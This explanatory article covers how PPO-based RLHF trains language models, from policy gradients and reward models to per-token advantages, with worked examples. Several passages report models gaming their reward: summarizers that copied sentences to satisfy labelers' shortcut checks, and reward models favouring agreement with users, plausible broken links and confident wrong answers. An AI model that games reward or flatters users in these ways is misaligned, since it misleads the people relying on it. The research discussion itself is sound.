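# Proximal Policy Optimization in RLHF for language models: how the training works and what it changes inside the model

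## What PPO and RLHF are, and how a language model is treated as a policy

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a neural network so that choices followed by a high score become more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is training in which the score comes from human preferences, usually through a second network trained on people's choices between responses. OpenAI used RLHF with PPO to train InstructGPT, the immediate predecessor of ChatGPT.

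### What a language model computes

A chatbot starts out as a network that predicts text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network then outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability. To write a response, the software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

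A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are the numbers it computes from each input, so they change with every prompt. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

GPT-2 and nearly all later chatbots are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. That version of GPT-2 has 36 layers and uses vectors of 1,280 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Each part computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the existing one. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.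 After the last layer, a final matrix converts the sum into one raw score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. A small change to an early layer's weights changes what that layer adds to the stream, and therefore the input to every later layer.

Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the network's weights on an enormous amount of text to raise the probability of the token that came next at each position. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Llama 3.1 405B Base, asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", produced "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training after pretraining, gave the name and the dates in office, then stopped.

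### A response as a series of actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that gives a probability to each possible action. A language model already has this form. Ziegler and colleagues use the model as a "probabilistic policy" by fixing the prompt and generating the tokens after it. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and an episode is one response, from its first token to the special token that marks the end.

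Language generation fits the reinforcement learning framework loosely in places. When a robot moves a leg, physics determines the next state, whereas the state after a token is just the old text with that token added. The reward is also unusually sparse. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), each time step was one token, but the reward model scored only the finished summary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes a bandit environment, in which the model receives a customer's prompt, gives one response, and the episode ends with a reward. This treats the whole response as a single action. PPO still updates the model token by token, so one score has to be divided among what may be hundreds of tokens. PPO uses a value model for this, which predicts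 at each token the reward still to come.

### Why next-token prediction cannot use a score

In next-token prediction, the training text supplies the correct token at every position, and the loss measures how little probability the network gave it. A score for a whole response provides no such target, because a low score does not identify which token was wrong or what should have replaced it. The score also cannot be backpropagated through the sampled tokens, because sampling is discrete. A slight change to the weights either leaves a sampled token the same or replaces it with a different one, so there is no useful gradient to follow.

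In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on good responses written by people. Stiennon and colleagues listed three problems with this method. The loss doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate poor demonstrations along with good ones. And a model trained only to continue human text can perform worse when it has to continue its own. Rejection sampling is a method between SFT and reinforcement learning. Developers generate many responses, keep those with the highest scores and fine-tune the model on them by next-token prediction. This uses the scores to select responses, but the model learns nothing from the discarded ones.

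Policy-gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, use the good and the bad responses alike. Schulman and colleagues give the usual estimate of the direction in which to move the weights as

$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $N$ is the number of sampled tokens, and $\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability the policy gave to the sampled token $a_i$ after the text $s_i$. The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes this token more likely, which is the same direction next-token prediction would take if $a_i$ were the target. $A_i$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. The method therefore amounts to next-token prediction on the model's own writing, with each token's gradient multiplied by its advantage, which can be negative. If every advantage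 were 1 and human text replaced the model's, this would be supervised fine-tuning.

The formula works because changing the weights changes only how often the model produces a given piece of text, while the reward for that text stays the same. The expected reward is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability times its reward. The gradient of this sum can be rewritten as an average over responses sampled from the model. Estimating it requires the value of each sampled response's reward, but not knowledge of how that reward was produced.

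Suppose a model answers with a single token, "yes" with probability 0.6 or "no" with probability 0.4, and that "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0. The gradient of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to the raw score for "yes" is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if the model draws "yes" and −0.6 if it draws "no". Multiplying each gradient by its reward gives an average of 0.6 × 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.6) × 0 = 0.24. If we first subtract the expected reward, 0.6, from each reward, the multipliers become 0.4 and −0.6. The average is still 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (−0.6) × (−0.6) = 0.24, but the variance across draws falls to a quarter of what it was. This reduction in variance is why PPO uses advantages instead of raw rewards, and why it keeps a value model to estimate the expected reward.

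### How far a policy has moved

The estimate holds only for the policy that wrote the samples. Generating text is expensive, so it is tempting to take many steps on one batch, but Schulman and colleagues report that doing this with the plain formula often leads to destructively large updates. Limiting the updates requires a measure of how far apart two policies are, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

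$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens. The old policy $Q$ gives each a probability of 0.5, and the new policy $P$ gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on the direction of the change. Moving from an even split to 0.99 and 0.01 gives a divergence of 0.64, while the reverse move gives 1.61, because making a rare token common produces a larger divergence than making a common token rare.

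RLHF uses KL divergence for two purposes that are easy to confuse. It can limit how far one round of updates moves the policy from the version that generated the samples. It can also serve as a penalty, called the KL penalty, that applies throughout training when the policy moves away from the reference model, a frozen copy from before the PPO stage.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced TRPO, which puts a hard cap on the KL divergence of each update. The method approximates a scheme that provably never lowers the expected return. However, its optimization step is complicated and does not work with some common network designs, such as a policy and value model that share weights. PPO has the same aim but is much simpler. It replaces the cap with clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set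 factor in one round.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the updates. Results on 49 Atari games were more mixed. PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 games, but over the last hundred episodes ACER, a more complicated algorithm, had the highest in 28 games and PPO in 19. Much of PPO's appeal was that it required changing only a few lines of existing code.

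In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. They showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, asked which was better, fitted a network to the answers and trained the agent on that network's scores. The backflip took about an hour of human time. They trained the robots with TRPO and the Atari game players with A2C, so RLHF did not begin with PPO and does not depend on it.

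In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used PPO to train a language model on human preferences, with GPT-2 as the policy. One task was to continue a book excerpt for 24 tokens in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Labelers picked the best of four continuations. After 5,000 such choices, people preferred the trained model to the model without this training 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 choices, the models copied whole sentences from the article, and the researchers called them "smart copiers". Labelers liked the results, but the researchers suspected that some were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, and that the policy had learned to satisfy this test.

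Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarization a year later with larger models and much closer supervision of the labelers. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for those of a supervised model ten times its size. Part of this gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced the preference for their summaries over the human ones by about five percentage points. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the training from summarization to the range of tasks OpenAI's customers requested. Labelers preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT later in 2022 (quoted by Lambert) described the training as the InstructGPT method with slight differences in data collection.

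That method has three stages. Labelers first write example responses, and developers fine-tune the base model on them. Labelers then compare the models' responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response a person would prefer. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model responds to new prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and PPO adjusts the fine-tuned model's weights to increase the score minus the KL penalty. Many developers have since replaced PPO with simpler related algorithms, or the reward model with automatic checks of the answer, but the loop of generating, scoring and updating is the same.

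### Teaching or drawing out

A robot controller in the 2017 experiments started from random weights, so reinforcement learning taught it everything it could do by the end. A language model reaches the PPO stage after pretraining on a large part of the written internet. In Lambert's example, the base model already named the right president, and the later training visibly changed everything after the name. This leaves open whether the PPO stage changes what a model can do, or mainly changes which of the things it could already write it produces when prompted. Elicitation means making an existing behaviour more likely or more reliable, while capability creation means making the model able to produce something it could not produce in practice before.

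Lambert long described training after the base model as elicitation, meaning that it draws out abilities the model already has. He now expects that view to hold only for lighter recipes, not for the compute-heavy reinforcement learning behind frontier models. His before-and-after example can't show whether the view holds for PPO, because Tülu 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and any of these could explain the tidier reply. Isolating PPO's effect requires comparing the supervised model just before PPO with the policy just after it.

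## From human comparisons to a reward model

PPO starts from a supervised model and learns from a reward model's scores, and both models depend on human work. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected a separate set of prompts for each of the three training stages.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labelers | From customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example response |
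| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

### Example responses

Labelers wrote most of the first set because customers seldom typed instructions into the original GPT-3, which left OpenAI with few real ones to use. The labelers invented tasks and wrote example responses. OpenAI trained a first model on those responses and put it online, and most later prompts came from customers who tried it. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for writing, such as a story or an advertisement. About 96% of the data was in English. The example responses were short, averaging 38 tokens for the labelers' own prompts and 88 for the customers'.

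Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first because the later stages can only work with responses that the model produces. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, a prompt in French asked the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and the model wrote three more story assignments. If most responses look like this, labelers have little worth ranking and PPO has few good responses to make more likely. After SFT, most responses are at least attempts at the task.

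Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic trained a 52-billion-parameter assistant without human demonstrations. Instead, they used context distillation, which trains a model to respond as it would if sample dialogues with a helpful assistant came before the prompt. They regard this as closer to prompting than to a supervised stage.

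InstructGPT's PPO training also started from a somewhat different model than the published SFT baseline. The baseline was trained on the demonstrations for 16 passes. Judging by its loss on unseen demonstrations, it was overfitting after the first pass, but further passes still improved its reward-model score and people's ratings. The models used to start PPO were trained on the demonstrations for only two passes, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Some of the measured gap between InstructGPT and the SFT baseline could therefore come from this difference rather than from PPO.

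### Forty people ranking responses

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates had to flag sensitive text, rank responses and write replies to delicate prompts. The researchers favoured those whose flags and rankings matched their own, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Of the 19 contractors who answered an anonymous survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and nine in ten had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

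For each prompt, a labeler saw between four and nine responses, mostly from supervised models. The labeler rated each response from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts, and then ranked all the responses. Ranking $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. Labelers could rank responses as tied, but the researchers left ties out of training.

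When labelers compared outputs to train InstructGPT's reward model, their instructions put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, truthfulness and harmlessness came first. The reward model therefore learned from comparisons based on different priorities than the ones labelers later used to judge the finished model.

### From choices to a score

A reward model is a language model in which a small layer replaces the matrix that gives one raw score per vocabulary token. This layer turns the final vector into a single number, usually at the last token of the response. OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to train InstructGPT policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could fit the comparisons better, but its training was less stable and PPO needed much more compute with it.

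Labelers provide choices and the network outputs numbers, so training needs a rule that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that A beats B at $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $p=e^{r}$ allows the score $r$ to be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ then gives

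$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the weights that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of each choice's probability. If the labeler preferred A, the loss for that pair is

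$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler chooses A and 1.31 if the labeler chooses B. The gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a choice the model considered unlikely changes the weights more than one it considered likely.

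Adding 5 to both scores gives 6.2 and 5.2. The difference is still 1, so the probability and the loss stay the same. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it before PPO by shifting all scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. A positive score then means that a response scored higher than the average demonstration. This single shift can't make scores comparable between prompts. Labelers only compared responses to the same prompt, so adding 3 to the score of every response to one prompt would also leave the loss unchanged. PPO can correct for much of such an offset because its value model estimates the expected reward for each prompt.

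The pairs from a ranking of $K$ responses overlap, since each response appears in $K-1$ of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. They then put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses, which stopped the overfitting. This also took less computation, because the network processed each response only once.

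### How often the reward model is right

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, hired from the same companies without the screening test, agreed on 77.3%. To test the reward model on new people, the researchers split the training labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, while the model correctly predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices and 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose data it had trained on.

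Disagreement among labelers limits how high these accuracies can go. If labelers agree 72.6% of the time, a model that always picked the majority's choice would match an individual labeler only 73% to 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if the labelers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the higher one if every pair was equally contentious. The reward model was therefore somewhere between nearly at the limit and about ten points below it. The small drop for held-out labelers suggests that it had learned more than the habits of individual labelers. However, all five groups had passed the same screening, which selected for agreement with OpenAI's researchers, so the test provides little evidence of how well the scores fit anyone else.

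Bai and colleagues screened their workers differently and found less agreement. They chose people for the quality of their conversations with the model and let them decide what "helpful" meant. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the early data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with these workers about 63% of the time. The largest reward model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the workers' did, possibly because fitting a model to many people's choices averages out some of their individual mistakes.

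PPO uses the size of the reward model's scores as well as their order, so the preference probabilities implied by the scores matter too. Bai and colleagues checked these probabilities for reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons and found that they closely matched workers' choices. For example, when the difference in scores implied a 73% preference, workers chose the higher-scoring response about that often. The match held for responses like those in the training data, and accuracy fell when both responses had high scores.

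### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison records which response a labeler preferred, but not why. InstructGPT's labelers also flagged invented facts and failures to follow instructions, but the loss used only their rankings. The reward model therefore learns features that preferred responses share, which can include ones the labelers did not care about or cared about only in some contexts. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened with hedging, because they had told labelers to reward appropriate uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the unknown factors. Lambert lists other patterns that get into preference data this way, including a preference for long answers, particular formatting and agreement with the user's opinions.

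Most information about the strength of a preference is also lost. Anthropic's interface let workers record how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. The difference between two scores reflects how predictable the choice is, not how much it matters. If 95% of people slightly prefer one wording to another, the Bradley–Terry model puts the scores almost 3 apart, whereas if 60% strongly prefer one answer to a moral question and 40% strongly prefer the other, the scores are only 0.4 apart.

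In Llama 2, Meta tried to account for how strongly people preferred one response over another by subtracting a margin $m$ inside the loss, which became $-\ln\sigma(r_A-r_B-m)$. In Lambert's example, a response rated 5 beats one rated 2, so the margin is 3 and training pushes their scores further apart than it would for a narrow win. Meta removed the margin in Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the models grew.

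Divided opinion is also hard to recover because OpenAI, to save money, had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so the data usually can't show whether a second person would have chosen differently. The Bradley–Terry model treats any disagreement between people as noise around one shared scale. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers on human feedback and concluded that it was still unclear how to collect feedback without bias when preferences are highly subjective.

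The reward model also learns from labelers' mistakes. Anthropic told its workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts. The workers often preferred responses with broken web links, although clicking on a link would have exposed the problem. A reward model trained on these choices learns to give higher scores to responses with plausible links.

Bai and colleagues found a similar failure when they tested their reward models on a question about how US presidential elections work. One response was an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web. The other was a fluent explanation that put the total number of electors at 270 and the number needed to win at 250, when the real figures are 538 and 270. The reward models scored the second response much higher. This was an unusually hard case, because a person had written that response for the test and the models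 had trained only on machine-written ones. It was also the worst of three confident errors in the test set. In all three, the reward model scored a misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

### Fresh comparisons every week

A reward model is most reliable on responses like those people compared. As PPO improves the policy, however, the policy produces more responses of a quality that was rare in the original data. InstructGPT's developers could collect new comparisons from the latest policy and repeat the last two stages, but most of their comparisons came from supervised models.

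Anthropic repeated the process regularly. Its first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons used responses from the context-distilled model. For the next 52,000, an early reward model chose the responses workers saw by picking the best of several, usually 16. The last 22,000 used responses from models already trained with RLHF. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, the team trained new reward models on the old and new comparisons together, trained new policies on their scores, and gave these policies to the workers. RLHF tends to make a model's responses less varied, so the team kept several versions in use at once.

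The comparisons became harder as the responses improved. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices in the first batch, 70% in the second and 67% in the third. To check that the new data helped for reasons other than its quantity, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons, one using only the first batch and the other drawing equally on all three. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on all three batches. This is likely because the later batches contained better responses, but the researchers also think the workers improved during the project, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

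### Newer reward models and AI judges

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the model had to give its highest score to the one good response out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1% overall but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Most of the other leading models scored below 60% on those instructions.

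A more accurate reward model did not reliably produce a better policy. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, each time starting from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests of ability. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similar policies, as long as they suited the training setup. Their policies' averages on the nine tests were close to the 60.3 reached with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

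In PPO, the reward model's starting point mattered more than its benchmark score. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they started from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, while the policy started from the Tülu 3 SFT model, even though both descend from the same base model. Benchmark scores predicted results much better when the reward model only had to pick the best of 16 finished responses, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. Unlike this selection, PPO changes the responses themselves, because it keeps moving the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

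Reward model benchmark results are also only weakly correlated with PPO results when the aim is to match individual people's tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation with results after PPO of 0.37 for its own benchmark, and 0.03 and 0.14 for two alternatives.

Developers can also replace the labelers with a language model, which either compares responses to produce training data for an ordinary reward model or judges the policy's responses directly. According to Lambert, models first became reliable enough for this with GPT-4. He writes that AI-generated comparisons perform about as well as human ones in academic studies, but that the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. General-purpose models did not beat the best specialised reward model on RewardBench 2 in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored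 76.5%.

Some AI judges write an assessment with reasons before giving a verdict, and they seem to improve more with size than reward models that output a single score. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the single-score models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved only slightly up to 70 billion, while the models that wrote out a judgement improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

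A judge can reach the correct verdict for bad reasons, and ordinary benchmarks check only the verdict. *R-Align* (2026) compares two judges of this kind, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to supervise an RLHF run, and the reward rose steadily in both. On separate tests of science, coding, instruction-following and general ability, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

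## The PPO update on a generated response, step by step

The PPO stage starts with an SFT model, a reward model and a set of prompts without answers. Training then repeats a cycle many times. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each one. PPO converts the score into an advantage for every token and updates the policy's weights. After a few passes over the batch, the software discards the responses and the updated policy generates new ones.

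Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on about two million responses in this way. For their style tasks, they used batches of 1,024 and made four updates on each, for a total of about 1,950 batches and 7,800 updates.

### The four models

PPO for language models uses four networks, two of which change during training.

| Model | What it computes | Changes during PPO? | Usual starting point |
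|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The probability of each next token, from which it generates responses | Yes | SFT model |
| Reference model | The probability the model gave the same tokens before PPO | No | SFT model |
| Reward model | One score for a finished response | No | Trained on human comparisons |
| Value model | The reward still to come, at each token | Yes | Reward model or SFT model |

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), Zheng, Dou and colleagues started the policy and the reference model from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model, and the value model from the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues also started InstructGPT's value model from its reward model. A value model can start from a reward model because the two have the same design. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), the reward model in OpenAI's 2019 code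 outputs a number at every token, but the code keeps only the last one. The value model also outputs a number at every token, and PPO uses all of them.

The reward model scores a finished response. The value model's task is harder in that it has to predict the total reward from an unfinished one, averaged over all the ways the policy might continue it. The right prediction changes as the policy changes, so the value model has to keep training alongside the policy.

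Training the value model also takes a lot of memory. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, about as much as the policy needs. The reference and reward models take less because they need no gradients. Some systems avoid a separate value network by adding a small second output layer to the policy.

### The loop

```
for each batch of prompts:

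    # 1. Generate and score
    responses = sample from the policy
    old_logp  = log-probability of each sampled token under the policy
    ref_logp  = log-probability of the same tokens under the reference
    V         = value model's prediction before each token
    score     = reward model's score for each finished response

    # 2. Form a reward for every token
    r[t]     = -beta * (old_logp[t] - ref_logp[t])
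    r[last]  = r[last] + score

    # 3. Estimate advantages, from the last token to the first
    next_A = 0;  next_V = 0
    for t = last, ..., 2, 1:
        delta     = r[t] + gamma * next_V - V[t]
        A[t]      = delta + gamma * lambda * next_A
        target[t] = A[t] + V[t]
        next_A = A[t];  next_V = V[t]

    # 4. Update the policy and the value model
    for each of K passes over the batch:
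        for each minibatch, in shuffled order:
            new_logp, new_V = recompute with the current weights
            ratio       = exp(new_logp - old_logp)
            clipped     = clip(ratio, 1 - epsilon, 1 + epsilon)
            policy_loss = -mean( min(ratio * A, clipped * A) )
            value_loss  =  mean( (new_V - target)^2 ) / 2
            take one step to reduce policy_loss + c * value_loss
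```

The old log-probabilities, the advantages and the targets stay fixed during the updates, while the policy's new probabilities and the value model's new predictions change at each step. Zheng and colleagues generated 128 responses at a time and trained on 32 of them per step, so one pass over the batch took four steps.

### A reward for every token

The reward model gives one score $R$ to the whole response, while the KL penalty applies at every token. The reward for token $t$ is

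$$r_t=-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\;+\;\begin{cases}R & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The log-ratio is positive when the policy gave the token a higher probability than the reference model did.

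Suppose the policy generates a three-token response with log-ratios of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. Compared with the reference model, it was about 22% more likely to choose the first token, 10% less likely to choose the second and 35% more likely to choose the third. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward model's score is 1.0, the rewards are

- $r_1=-0.1\times 0.2=-0.02$
- $r_2=-0.1\times(-0.1)=0.01$
- $r_3=-0.1\times 0.3+1.0=0.97$

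The second token earns a small bonus, although the term is supposed to be a penalty. The log-ratio can be negative on a single token, but its average over the tokens the policy draws is the KL divergence, which is never negative.

Because token probabilities multiply, the log-ratios of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the whole response. In the example they add up to 0.4, so the total reward is 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96. Ziegler and colleagues write the penalty in this whole-response form. Splitting it across tokens leaves the total unchanged but places each part of the penalty at the token where the policy differed from the reference model. In the first batch the two models are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and the score is the only reward.

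### From rewards to advantages

Suppose the value model predicted a total of 0.5 from the prompt alone, 0.6 after the first token and 0.8 after the second. These are $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$, the predictions made just before each token. The first step towards an advantage is to measure how much each token changed the outlook:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t$$

This is the reward received at the token plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction. No reward comes after the last token, so $V_4$ is 0.

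A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Lambert writes that virtually all RLHF implementations set it to 1 because the score applies to the whole response. With $\gamma=0.99$, the final score would be scaled down to 14% at the first token of a 200-token response. He thinks discounting may become useful again for agents that take separate actions, such as running code and browsing the web.

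PPO then combines each $\delta$ with the ones that follow it. The method is generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots:

$$A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

The calculation runs backwards from the end of the response, where the next advantage is 0. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight later changes in the outlook receive. With the common setting of 0.95, the example gives:

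| Token | Reward | Value before | Value after | $\delta_t$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.08 + 0.95 × 0.3715 ≈ 0.433 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.21 + 0.95 × 0.17 ≈ 0.372 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.170 |

All three advantages are positive, so PPO tries to make all three tokens more likely. Many implementations first rescale the advantages across the batch.

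With $\lambda=0$, each advantage would be $\delta_t$: 0.08, 0.21 and 0.17. A token's credit would then depend entirely on the value model's next prediction. With $\lambda=1$, each advantage would be the reward received from that token onwards minus the prediction, which gives 0.46, 0.38 and 0.17. These advantages don't depend on later predictions, but they include all the randomness in how the later tokens were sampled. A good opening sentence followed by an unlucky mistake would get a low advantage, and PPO would need many samples to average out this randomness.

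The 2015 paper describes this as a tradeoff between bias and variance. More samples reduce variance but not bias, and a biased gradient can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data. Setting $\lambda$ below 1 introduces bias only when the value model is inaccurate.

### How one score becomes credit for each token

In the example, the value model predicted 0.5 at the start and the response received 0.96, which is 0.46 more than predicted. The three $\delta$ values also add up to 0.46. They divide this difference among the tokens according to where the value model's prediction changed, with the largest share going to the second token.

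A different final score changes every advantage. If the reward model had given the same response 0.3 instead of 1.0, the last reward would be 0.27 and the advantages would be −0.199, −0.294 and −0.530. PPO would make all three tokens less likely despite the positive score, because the value model had predicted a higher return. The last token would have the most negative advantage because the predictions had been rising until then.

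With three tokens, the final score reaches the first one almost undiminished, but in a long response much less of it reaches the early tokens. Each step back multiplies a later $\delta$ by 0.95, so the final $\delta$ counts for about 60% of its value ten tokens earlier, 8% fifty tokens earlier and 0.6% a hundred tokens earlier. Expanding the formula shows that the advantage of an early token in a long response is close to a weighted average of the value model's later predictions, minus its prediction before the token. The next 60 predictions carry about 95% of the weight. The reward model's score therefore affects that token mainly through what the value model has learned from the scores of earlier responses.

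### Training the value model

The value model learns by comparing its predictions with what happened. Its loss is the average squared error,

$$L_V=\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V_\phi(s_t)-\hat{V}_t\right)^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the value model's weights, $T$ is the number of tokens and $\hat{V}_t$ is the target. The target can be the total reward actually received from token $t$ onwards, which is 0.96, 0.98 and 0.97 in the example. Implementations with GAE often use the advantage plus the old prediction instead, which gives 0.933, 0.972 and 0.970. With these targets, the errors equal the advantages and the loss starts at about 0.059. Training raises all three predictions towards the targets.

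This gradually raises the total reward a response needs for PPO to reinforce it. If the value model learned to predict 0.96 for this prompt, another response with a total reward of 0.96 would be no better than predicted, and PPO would reinforce only responses that scored higher.

When the policy and value model share parameters, training has to combine their losses into a weighted sum, and the constant $c$ in the pseudocode sets the balance. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses the same kind of sum. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text to the PPO objective and called this version PPO-ptx. Unless they state otherwise, "InstructGPT" in their paper means a model trained this way, so its PPO stage also included a gradient unrelated to human preferences.

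### Where the value model can mislead

If the value model in the example had predicted 1.1 instead of 0.6 after the first token, with everything else unchanged, the second token's $\delta$ would have fallen to −0.29 and its advantage to −0.129. PPO would then have made the second token less likely, even though the response scored well, because the value model's prediction before that token was too high.

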